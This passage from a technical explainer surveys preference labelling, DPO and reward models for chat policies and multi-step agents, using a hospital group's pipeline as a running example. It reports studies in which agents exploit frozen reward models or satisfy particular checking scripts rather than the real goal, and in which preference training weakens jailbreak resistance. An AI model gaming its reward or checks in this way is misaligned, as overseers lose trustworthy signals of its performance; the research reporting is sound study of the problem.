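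The crucial assumption is that the errors are unrelated. In this example, the left-hand side is about 0.10. If the better teacher's errors correlate with the student's at above about 0.25, and the worse teacher's don't correlate with them at all, the inequality fails and training makes the student worse. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors. The benchmark results suggest that this problem was manageable for the Qwen pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for other models.

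### Where the size rule fails

Preferring a larger model's responses to a smaller model's doesn't always improve the policy. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The policy improved more as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then the improvement levelled off. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the policy worse than it had started. They suspect that both responses in those pairs were much better than anything the policy could write, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour in the rejected ones. Preferred responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy, gave a gain of only 2.1 points.

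A larger model can also be worse in some ways. The table shows average scores on tests of how well models refuse unsafe requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are better on both.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Tülu 3 data, rated by GPT-4o | 95.6 | 79.1 |
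| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Training on any of the three preference datasets weakened resistance to jailbreaks, and the Qwen pairs that did best on general benchmarks weakened it most. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model, which scores 57.6, is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, which scores 71.1. Choosing preferred responses by model size therefore trained the policy to imitate the model that was less resistant to jailbreaks.

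Delta learning therefore suggests that scoring is unnecessary for broad improvement on general benchmarks, at least when GPT-4o would do the scoring. The study includes no policy trained on human preferences, and it doesn't test specialised writing. A larger model might write clearer replies to patients but be too quick to reassure them, and a policy trained on labels from the size rule would learn both habits. The hospital group could check this with a small test in which clinicians compare 100 pairs of drafts from the two models, marking caution separately from overall quality. If the larger model is less cautious, the group will need labels that depend on the content of each draft.

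## How do agents that act over many steps compare?

A reply to a patient is a single output, but an agent takes many actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. One early comparison of human labels with a program's labels for such agents used Atari games.

### Human preferences against the game score

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine games without seeing the score. Each agent first imitated a few games played by an expert. It then played 50 million steps with a reward model as its only source of reward, while an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator was a contractor in some runs and, in the others, a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. The longest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, covering less than 1% of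 the agent's play.

The program's labels usually worked at least as well as human labels. Human labels gave better results only in Beamrider. Results were similar in most games, and human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The main reason is that the contractors rewarded behaviour they thought would lead to points. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

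The test favoured the program because its labels came from the game score, which was also used to grade the agents. Only one run per game used the full set of human labels. The experiment shows that people are poor at conveying a goal that a program already measures exactly, but the hospital group has a rather different problem.

Another result matters more for the five-step pipeline, where the reward model stops learning once the clinicians have finished. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. No frozen model did significantly better than one that kept receiving labels. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they overoptimised the frozen models, finding loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

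They also tried to improve the reward model with unlabelled game frames, but this helped little and made training less stable. SURF later successfully used a different kind of self-training on simulated robots.

### What changes when the output is a trajectory

The hospital group might build an agent to arrange follow-up appointments. The agent would take about 12 actions to read a patient's message, open the record, search the clinics' calendars, book a slot and send a confirmation. If it chooses the wrong clinic at the eighth action, the booking fails, but the label "failed" doesn't identify which action caused the failure.

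*RRO* (2025) describes the two usual ways to score such a trajectory. An outcome reward model gives the whole trajectory $\tau$ one score, $r(x,\tau)$. A process reward model gives the action $a_t$ at each step $t$ its own score, $r(s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at that step.

Scoring the whole trajectory allows for different routes to the same result, but it is hard to do well because the decisive evidence may be one detail in one screenshot. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Adding other screenshots from the same trajectory made the verdicts worse, even though the decisive screenshot was always present. Adding the same amount of random image noise did not, so distracting content, rather than length alone, made the verdicts worse.

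People find these judgments difficult too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of phone agents and marked each task as a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average.

Errors also compound. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes 74% of 15-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step ones. A mistake also changes the agent's later inputs. After opening the wrong patient's record, for example, the agent may reach screens that no labelled trajectory included, and the reward model is probably least reliable on those screens.

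Then there is the problem of sharing one label among many actions. Ibarz and colleagues gave every observation $o$ its own score and added the scores within each clip. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two clips, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{o \in c_1} r(o) - \sum_{o \in c_2} r(o)\Big)$$

A single comparison raises the score of every moment in the preferred clip equally. The reward model needs many comparisons to separate the important moments from the rest. If clips in which the agent hits the ball are repeatedly preferred to clips with the same background but no hit, the model gradually learns to give the hit a higher score.

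Developers can also estimate the value of an action by trying it. *RRO* samples several continuations after the action and averages their outcomes. If six of eight continuations succeed after the booking agent opens the cardiology calendar, that action scores 0.75. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15, and it takes a lot of computation. Testing two candidate actions this way at each of 12 steps would take 192 continuations. Developers also need a way to return the software to the same state before each continuation and a way to judge the outcomes.

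*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the extra sampling. Its generative reward model labels every step and then gives a verdict on the outcome, but training rewards only the verdict. The idea is that learning to predict the outcome will teach the model to check the steps. This should work when judging the outcome requires following the steps. If the last screen alone reveals the outcome, the step labels could stay poor without affecting the verdict.

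### How ranked trajectories become DPO pairs

DPO extends to trajectories with very little change. Write $h_t$ for the task and everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

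The environment responds in the same way whether the policy or the reference chose the action, so its terms cancel in the ratio between them. What remains is a sum over the agent's own actions:

$$\log \rho(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The DPO loss has the same form as before and depends on this sum for the preferred trajectory minus the sum for the rejected one.

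DPO pushes up the log-probability of every action in the preferred trajectory equally, and pushes down every action in the rejected one equally. If the booking agent opened a useless menu on its way to a successful booking, DPO makes that detour more likely too. But if two trajectories begin with the same seven actions and the same responses, the terms for those actions cancel, and training affects only what happened after the trajectories diverged. The label is therefore much more precise when a pair shares a long beginning.

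*OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to do online research, compares whole trajectories. It samples several for each task, pairs each of the two highest-scoring ones with each of the two lowest, and keeps a pair only if the preferred trajectory has a higher score. Each task gives up to four pairs, and the final dataset has about 21,000.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) adds more checks because its pairs form a benchmark for reward models. Three models that did not write the trajectories score each one from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. The benchmark includes pairs whose scores differ by only one point as well as pairs with larger gaps. Another judge then compares the two trajectories directly, and the pair is kept only if this verdict matches the scores. Two people also check a sample. A group making training data could use most of these checks, although dropping the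 pairs where the verdict and scores disagree removes many of the hard cases.

Pairs can also compare two possible actions at a single step, given the same history. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes whole-trajectory DPO as coarse but stable, and says step-level DPO is focused but can be noisy. It adds pairs of action groups, such as all the actions taken to find a free appointment, and trains on all three levels together. This combination beat earlier methods on three benchmarks of long tasks.

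### Scoring kinds of task the reward model has not seen

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on three kinds of task and used it on nine. The training tasks were shopping on a website (Webshop), household chores in a text game (AlfWorld) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). The gold labels came from the environments, which report whether the agent finished or how far it got.

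The agent first learned from expert trajectories on a quarter of the training tasks, then explored the other three-quarters by tree search. From a promising state, the search sampled up to five next actions, played each one through to the end and recorded the outcome. It used these outcomes to update the average value of each earlier state. For example, if a state has an average value of 0.5 after four visits and two new branches both succeed, its value rises to $(4 \times 0.5 + 2)/6 = 0.67$. The reward model learned to predict these values from the trajectory so far.

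To test it, Xia and colleagues sampled five trajectories per task from an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the one with the highest score. The table compares the results with those from a single attempt. Most of its figures measure progress towards the goal.

| Task | Used to train the reward model | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| AlfWorld | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 |
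| SciWorld | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI | No | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Jericho | No | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL | No | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | No | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | No | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| Weighted average | | 52.7 | 61.5 |

Results improved on five of the six unfamiliar kinds of task. The extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because prompting a language model to choose among the five attempts gave an average of only 52.1. A reward model that scores trajectories the way DPO does reached 54.7.

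Although the reward model was trained only on trajectories from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it also raised the average score of the stronger 70-billion-parameter version from 62.4 to 74.9. This is encouraging because stronger models' mistakes are much harder for judges of maths answers to catch.

Xia and colleagues chose this design because fine-tuning the policy generalised badly. Fine-tuning it on one of the three training tasks lowered its results on the other two by 8 to 44 points. A reward model trained on one task usually improved results on the others, and any drop was slight. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a policy more likely to take the particular actions in its training data and less likely to take others, while a reward model depends less on the exact wording of the actions.

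AgentRM can also guide an attempt while it is under way by scoring possible next actions and keeping the five most promising branches. This step-by-step search raised the average to 63.3. However, neither method trains the policy, so every task needs the extra sampling. Pairing the best of the five with the worst would give DPO data, but Xia and colleagues didn't try it. Going by their results, a policy trained on pairs from a few kinds of task might get worse at the rest.

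### How many labels an agent's reward model needs

Very few preferences may be enough for a simple goal. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a commercial video game in which a player runs to one of three launch pads, a trip of about ten seconds. They wanted the agent to use one particular pad. A program supplied the preferences, ranking that pad above the other two, reaching any pad above reaching none, and shorter trips above longer ones.

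After training on about 100 comparisons, Jelley and colleagues' reward model ordered more than 90% of held-out pairs correctly. They estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour. About 15 trajectories are enough to produce them, since every trajectory in a sample was compared with every other. The reward model was built on the agent's own network, which had already learned from almost 10,000 hours of human play. A version built on random features was less accurate at every training-set size.

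An agent trained with a good reward model could still perform poorly. Training worked well for the left-hand pad, but after a day the agent reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time. Of its earlier successful trips there, 1% had begun on the right-hand side, where half of all games start. From those positions, it rarely did anything the reward model could reinforce. Fine-tuning the agent first on the 20% of recorded trips that the reward model scored highest solved this problem.

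Reward models for software engineering need far more labels. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a reported fault, using test scripts to provide the correct labels. When the model was trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled trajectories, letting it choose from more attempts could make the result worse, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly. With more than 20,000 trajectories, results generally kept improving as the pool grew. A reward model trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of about 48 points, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

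So the hospital group's 400 labels might be plenty for one narrow question, such as whether the agent booked the right clinic, but not for judging every kind of administrative task.

Shum and colleagues also found that picking the best trajectory is a poor test of a reward model meant for training. Two early versions improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but when used as the reward in reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other to collapse. The version that led to collapse was much worse at separating successes from failures across all trajectories, and its calibration error was three times as large. The same weakness would affect preference pairs, which need a sound judgment of both the preferred and the rejected trajectory.

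An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the final reward model's scores solved 3 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, than one trained on test results alone.

### Replacing a checking script with a reward model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about agents in *RLAnything*, where they report that signals from their reward model outperform outcomes that rely on human labels. They worked mainly with AlfWorld and with OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs.

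Their system trains three things at once. The policy learns from a reward for each step that combines the final outcome with the reward model's opinion of the step. Let $O$ be 1 if the trajectory succeeded and −1 if it failed, and let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be separate judgments of the step, each 1 or −1. The reward is

$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

with $\lambda = 1$ and three judgments per step. If the booking agent fails overall but two of three judgments approve of its fourth action, that action's reward is $-1 + \tfrac13 = -0.67$. An action with three approvals in a failed trajectory gets 0, so a good step in a bad attempt escapes most of the blame.

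The reward model also learns from $R$, with each judgment receiving a reward of $R \times S_j$. In the example, the two approvals receive −0.67 each and the disapproval receives 0.67, so the reward model becomes less likely to approve similar steps. With $\lambda = 1$, $R$ can never have the opposite sign to the outcome, so the outcome trains the reward model at every step except those where all its judgments contradict the outcome and $R$ is zero.

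Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that the average of many independent judgments will rank a step from a successful trajectory above one from a failed trajectory, provided that the judge does better than chance overall. More precisely, the chance of approving the first kind of step and the chance of disapproving the second must add up to more than 1. If they add up to $\mu$, the probability of the correct ranking is at least

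$$1 - e^{-m(\mu-1)^2/4}$$

This guarantees little at the scale they used. With three judgments, the bound is at most 53%, even for a perfect judge.

A language model also rewrites tasks to be harder when the policy succeeds at them more than 80% of the time, and easier when it succeeds less than 20% of the time, guided by the reward model's notes on what went wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed as each part is added to training.

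| What training changes | OSWorld, training tasks | OSWorld, other programs | AlfWorld, familiar | AlfWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Policy | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training the policy with a fixed reward model. On computer tasks, also training the reward model added 1.3 points on the training tasks and 0.2 on the others. The other tasks are the better test, and the total gain of 5.2 points on them amounts to about seven more tasks out of 139.

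For the comparison with "human labels", Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a policy using only the step judgments of the reward model after this training. In their training curves, this policy did better than one trained on outcomes alone. In the computer-use experiments, the policy and the reward model started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the policy wasn't simply copying a larger one.

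The result is interesting, but much narrower than the claim suggests. The reward model that appeared to outperform outcome labels had been trained on them, through $O$ in the formula above, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could have done without those labels.

The "human-labelled" outcomes came from checking scripts that people had written, not from people judging the trajectories. These scripts look for a particular file or setting when the agent finishes, and they are sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues ran an AI judge on about 1,000 trajectories from another benchmark, and it disagreed with the script on 71 of them. People who checked those cases without knowing which verdict came from the judge agreed with it more often than with the script.

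The policy was trained with reinforcement learning and received a separate reward for every step of each new attempt, whereas a stored preference pair would have kept only the ranking of two trajectories.

The advantage may also have little to do with accuracy, since after the full training the reward model's step scores predicted the outcome of computer tasks correctly only 60.4% of the time. The step scores may instead help by separating failed attempts from one another. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the script gives them the same score and the policy learns nothing, but the step scores can still be higher for the attempts that got further. Combining outcomes and step scores worked better than using either alone, which fits this explanation.

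### A second test against scripts

SeekJudge, published a few months later, is in some ways a cleaner comparison. A person labelled about 20 trajectories in detail, and the developers used these to refine the written criteria for a judge built from large language models. That judge then labelled trajectories for almost 11,000 tasks, none of them from OSWorld, and the developers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate it. SeekJudge used very few human labels, but most of its judging ability came from larger models.

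SeekJudge returns a score for the trajectory, $S^{\text{traj}}$, and one for each of its $N$ steps. The reward adds them together, with the steps averaged:

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S^{\text{step}}_k$$

Wan and colleagues trained two policies in each of three parts of OSWorld, one with this reward and one with the benchmark's own scripts. The scripts also graded every policy, which should have favoured the policies trained with them. The table gives average success on tasks outside the training set.

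| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking scripts | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

SeekJudge beat the scripts by 3.3 points on average, nearly three times the standard error. On the training tasks, however, the scripts gave the higher success rate. Each part of OSWorld had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so policies trained on the scripts may have learned to satisfy those particular checks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the other two model-based judges did clearly worse than the scripts, so a reward model is worth using in place of a script only if it is good.

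### Preference pairs with GPT-4o as the judge

In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to train UI-TARS-2B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. For each instruction and screenshot in a public dataset, the model proposed ten next actions, and GPT-4o scored each from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o had access to the correct answers when scoring, so the tasks had labelled outcomes, and the method would need changes to work on new tasks without known answers. Each preference pair also consisted of two single actions rather than two whole trajectories.

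Luo and colleagues made the pairs in two ways. In the first, they preferred the correct answer to any proposal that scored below 80, and in the second, they preferred the higher-scoring of two proposals. They tested the policies on OSWorld with a limit of 15 or 50 actions per task. The figures are average success rates over three runs, with the change from the original policy in brackets.

| Training pairs | Up to 15 actions | Up to 50 actions |
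|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91 | 8.83 |
| Correct answer against proposal | 9.18 (+33%) | 9.01 (+2%) |
| Proposal against proposal | 8.46 (+22%) | 8.88 (+1%) |
| Both kinds | 9.33 (+35%) | 8.24 (−7%) |

The relative gains of 22% to 35% amount to at most 2.4 percentage points, or about nine more tasks out of 369. With 50 actions, two of the policies gained almost nothing and the third got worse.

Luo and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate over longer runs, and they report hardware failures during some of the 50-action tests. Another possible explanation is that DPO mostly made the agent faster at tasks it could already do. In the table, the original policy improved from 6.91 to 8.83 when it had more time, which is nearly what the trained policies achieved with 15 actions. Training on pairs of single actions could plausibly have this effect, because it rewards the right click on the current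 screen. But the pairs contain no examples of noticing an earlier mistake and going back, and one of the failures Luo and colleagues describe is an agent repeating the same wrong action.

Pairing proposals with each other gave the weakest result with 15 actions. It was the only version that didn't use the correct answer as an output. Most proposals scored close to zero, so many of these pairs would have compared two bad actions. No policy in the study learned from human preferences, so the results don't show how GPT-4o's labels compare with people's.

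### Predicting the outcome from a few examples

A reward model can also adapt to each new task if someone labels a few attempts at it. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents Precog-RM, which turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then condenses the whole sequence into a single point. It is trained on other tasks to place successful and failed attempts at the same task far apart.

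For a new task, Precog-RM averages the points of the labelled successes and those of the labelled failures. If a new attempt lies at distance $d_{\text{pass}}$ from the first average and $d_{\text{fail}}$ from the second, the predicted probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{pass}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{pass}}} + e^{-d_{\text{fail}}}} = \sigma(d_{\text{fail}} - d_{\text{pass}})$$

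Distances of 1.0 and 2.5 give a probability of 0.82. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with the difference in distances as the margin, and the new task requires no retraining.

Gill and colleagues tested this with three language models on customer service, function calling and simulated medical consultations, using the benchmarks' own outcomes as gold labels. With about 33 labelled attempts per task, Precog-RM ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 78% to 95% of the time. With only two successes and two failures, it was at least as accurate as the best simpler method with eight of each. It also worked on agents it hadn't trained on, but not on unfamiliar benchmarks, where it did no better than an untrained network.

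A version of Precog-RM predicts the result while the agent is still working. Gill and colleagues used it to shorten reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B on the retail part of the customer service benchmark. If the predicted probability of success or failure passed a threshold, they stopped the attempt and used the predicted outcome as the reward. The table shows three of the configurations.

| Training | Computing saved | Test tasks solved |
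|---|---|---|
| No training | | 20.8% |
| True outcomes only | 0% | 35.0% |
| Cautious early stopping | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| More early stopping | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Most early stopping | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The policy kept 78% of the improvement with nearly half the computing saved. The 3.1-point difference is within one standard deviation of the runs with true outcomes. However, there were only three runs of each kind, and results generally fell as predictions replaced more of the true outcomes.

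The same predictions could label preference pairs, although Gill and colleagues didn't test that. Someone would have to check a few attempts at every task and find both successes and failures among them, which is impossible for tasks that the agent always fails. The method might suit the booking agent, which repeats the same few tasks many times. It looks less suitable for clinical judgment, because predictions from unfinished attempts at the medical consultations were close to chance.

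## What goes wrong as training continues, and where should new human labels go?

Suppose the hospital group trains its policy on the 20,000 pseudo-labelled pairs, samples new drafts, labels them with the same reward model and trains again. This risks overoptimisation, which the group can't detect from the reward model's average score because that score will probably rise each round whether or not the replies improve.

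### How far a score can be pushed

Measuring overoptimisation takes more judgments than can affordably be collected from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised outputs against a smaller model's score, and recorded the larger model's score for the same outputs. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

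Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Choosing the best of $n$ outputs gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly it turns into a loss. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero gain at $d = a/b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, the best result would come from choosing among about 150 outputs. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

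More labels raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A group with only 400 comparisons may do better than these results suggest, because the reward models came from the GPT-3 family and current language models can often judge fairly well before any preference training.

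A larger policy did not overoptimise more. It started with a higher gold score and so gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning didn't help much, because it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance.

### Why the best score is partly luck

Choosing the best of many outputs also selects the reward model's mistakes. Write the score as $s = g + e$, where $g$ is true quality and $e$ is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with a known score:

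$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is error. When both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of four drafts has an expected score of about 1.5 and an expected quality of 0.7. With 64 drafts, these rise to 3.3 and 1.7. The larger search finds a better draft, but the score overstates its quality by more than twice as much. The lowest-scoring draft is underrated by a similar amount, so the expected gap in scores between the two drafts is twice the gap in quality.

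This kind of error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under these assumptions quality always rises with the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose the clinicians labelled drafts of 80 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they included safety advice. A reward model could learn to score longer drafts higher. That would usually be right within this range, but the model could also give a high score to a 600-word draft from the policy in which the advice is hard to find.

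### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses, and varied the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

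With a weak penalty, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined first. Correcting for summary length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

The training statistics were little help in finding the peak. For DPO, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had much relation to how often its summaries won. The hospital group would therefore need clinicians to compare replies from several saved versions of the policy, including some from early in training.

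### How the number of labels limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the amount of safe training to the number of gold comparisons. In their model, the gain in true quality satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_g\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the spread of quality among outputs, $K$ is the divergence from the starting policy, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. $p$ is the chance that an output in the pool is a candidate answer to a new task, so it represents how well labels carry over between tasks. Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, because the labels can't support any more improvement beyond that.

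If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the number of clinicians' comparisons from 400 to 20,000 raises the ceiling by about 65%. The 20,000 pseudo-labels don't raise it, because the group computed them from the original 400 comparisons. The theory is too pessimistic in assuming that the starting policy has no information about quality, since a pretrained language model has plenty.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. But the returns clearly diminish, so it matters where each new label goes.

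### D2PO: keeping the reward model up to date

New labels can correct the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting training into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Retraining the reward model removes some of the harm from unfamiliar outputs, but training still favours familiar outputs that the reward model overrates.

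*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested such a method with DPO. Both the policy and the reward model start with 1,600 gold preferences. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Sample two outputs for a prompt from the current policy.
2. Let the reward model choose the winner, and train the policy on that pair with DPO.
3. After a set number of pairs, send a few to the gold source. On one task, this was 2 of every 32.
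4. Train the reward model on the new gold labels only, and the policy on them too. Then discard the old pairs and sample again.

The pseudo-labels never train the reward model, so its own mistakes don't become its training data.

Singhal and colleagues tested what happens without the updates by freezing a reward model trained on 50,000 gold preferences and tracking its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs. Accuracy fell on most tasks, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. This fits the failures of frozen reward models in Atari games. The updated model had far fewer gold labels, yet its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved.

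The four main tasks used small language models. The table compares D2PO with a method that trained the policy on the same number of gold labels but no pseudo-labels.

| Task | Source of gold labels | New gold labels | Pseudo-labels | Result with D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | Program | 1,000 | 16,000 | Reached the top score sooner |
| Use words from a list of 30 | Program | 4,000 | 64,000 | Higher score |
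| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | Two language models' probabilities | 2,000 | 64,000 | Higher score |
| Work through arithmetic | Program | 2,000 | 32,000 | No clear saving |

After an initial 1,600 gold preferences, D2PO needed 100 more to reach a score of about 35 (1,700 in total), while the gold-only method needed 300 more (1,900 in total). The paper reports this result for the word-list task, but that task has a maximum score of 30, so the result probably belongs to the noun task.

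Pseudo-labels seem to help partly by adding variety. On the word-list task, training four times on each batch of gold labels gave a score of 16.2, but training 16 times reduced it to 2.1. New pseudo-labelled pairs let the policy train for longer without repeating the same few examples.

A high score on these tasks doesn't mean good writing. One of the best-scoring outputs on the noun task was a string of unconnected nouns. For a more realistic test, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions, with gold labels from GPT-4 in one experiment and a public reward model in another. D2PO had higher gold scores in both. On AlpacaEval 2, however, all the models they tested had length-corrected win rates between about 6% and 10%, and D2PO had no consistent advantage.

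Singhal and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own reward model. Training failed on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the word list, though it gave the best result on the task based on language models' probabilities. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels damaged its ability to judge. A separate judge trained with DPO on gold labels alone worked about as well as the ordinary reward model, so keeping the policy and the judge separate seems to matter more than the type of judge.

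D2PO is good evidence that a reward model needs labels on recent outputs. It is weaker evidence about how much clinicians' time the method would save, because none of the new gold labels came from people.

### How errors build up over repeated rounds

Repeated DPO can amplify mistakes even if the reward model never becomes less accurate. Many developers use the policy from one round as the reference for the next. With the same scores in every round and training that reaches the exact optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is

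$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore move the policy as far as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. If the reward model gives warm but inaccurate replies an extra half point, that half point counts three times. The change in each round looks small because the policy stays close to that round's reference, but the reference also moves from round to round.

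In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. A reward model labelled new outputs after each round, and Fu and Xue flipped some labels at random. The table shows how often a small GPT-4.1 model preferred the policy's replies to those of the model before preference training.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
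| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |

The policy was still improving in the third round when trained on clean labels, but when 10% of the labels were flipped, it lost part of its earlier gain in that round. Its win rate on prompts from another dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. A group that evaluated the policy only after the second round would have had no reason to stop training.

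Fu and Xue's remedy is to use a weighted average of all the earlier policies' parameters as the next reference. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%, compared with 65.9% for robust DPO, which corrects for an assumed flip rate. Averaging probably helps by keeping the reference closer to the starting model, but it can't correct a bias that every version of the policy has learned. The experiment didn't test for such a bias because its added errors were random.

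### When the policy learns to exploit the judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show for how long training without labels can look successful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems. The model solved each problem and then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" about its own solution. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards based on the known answers.

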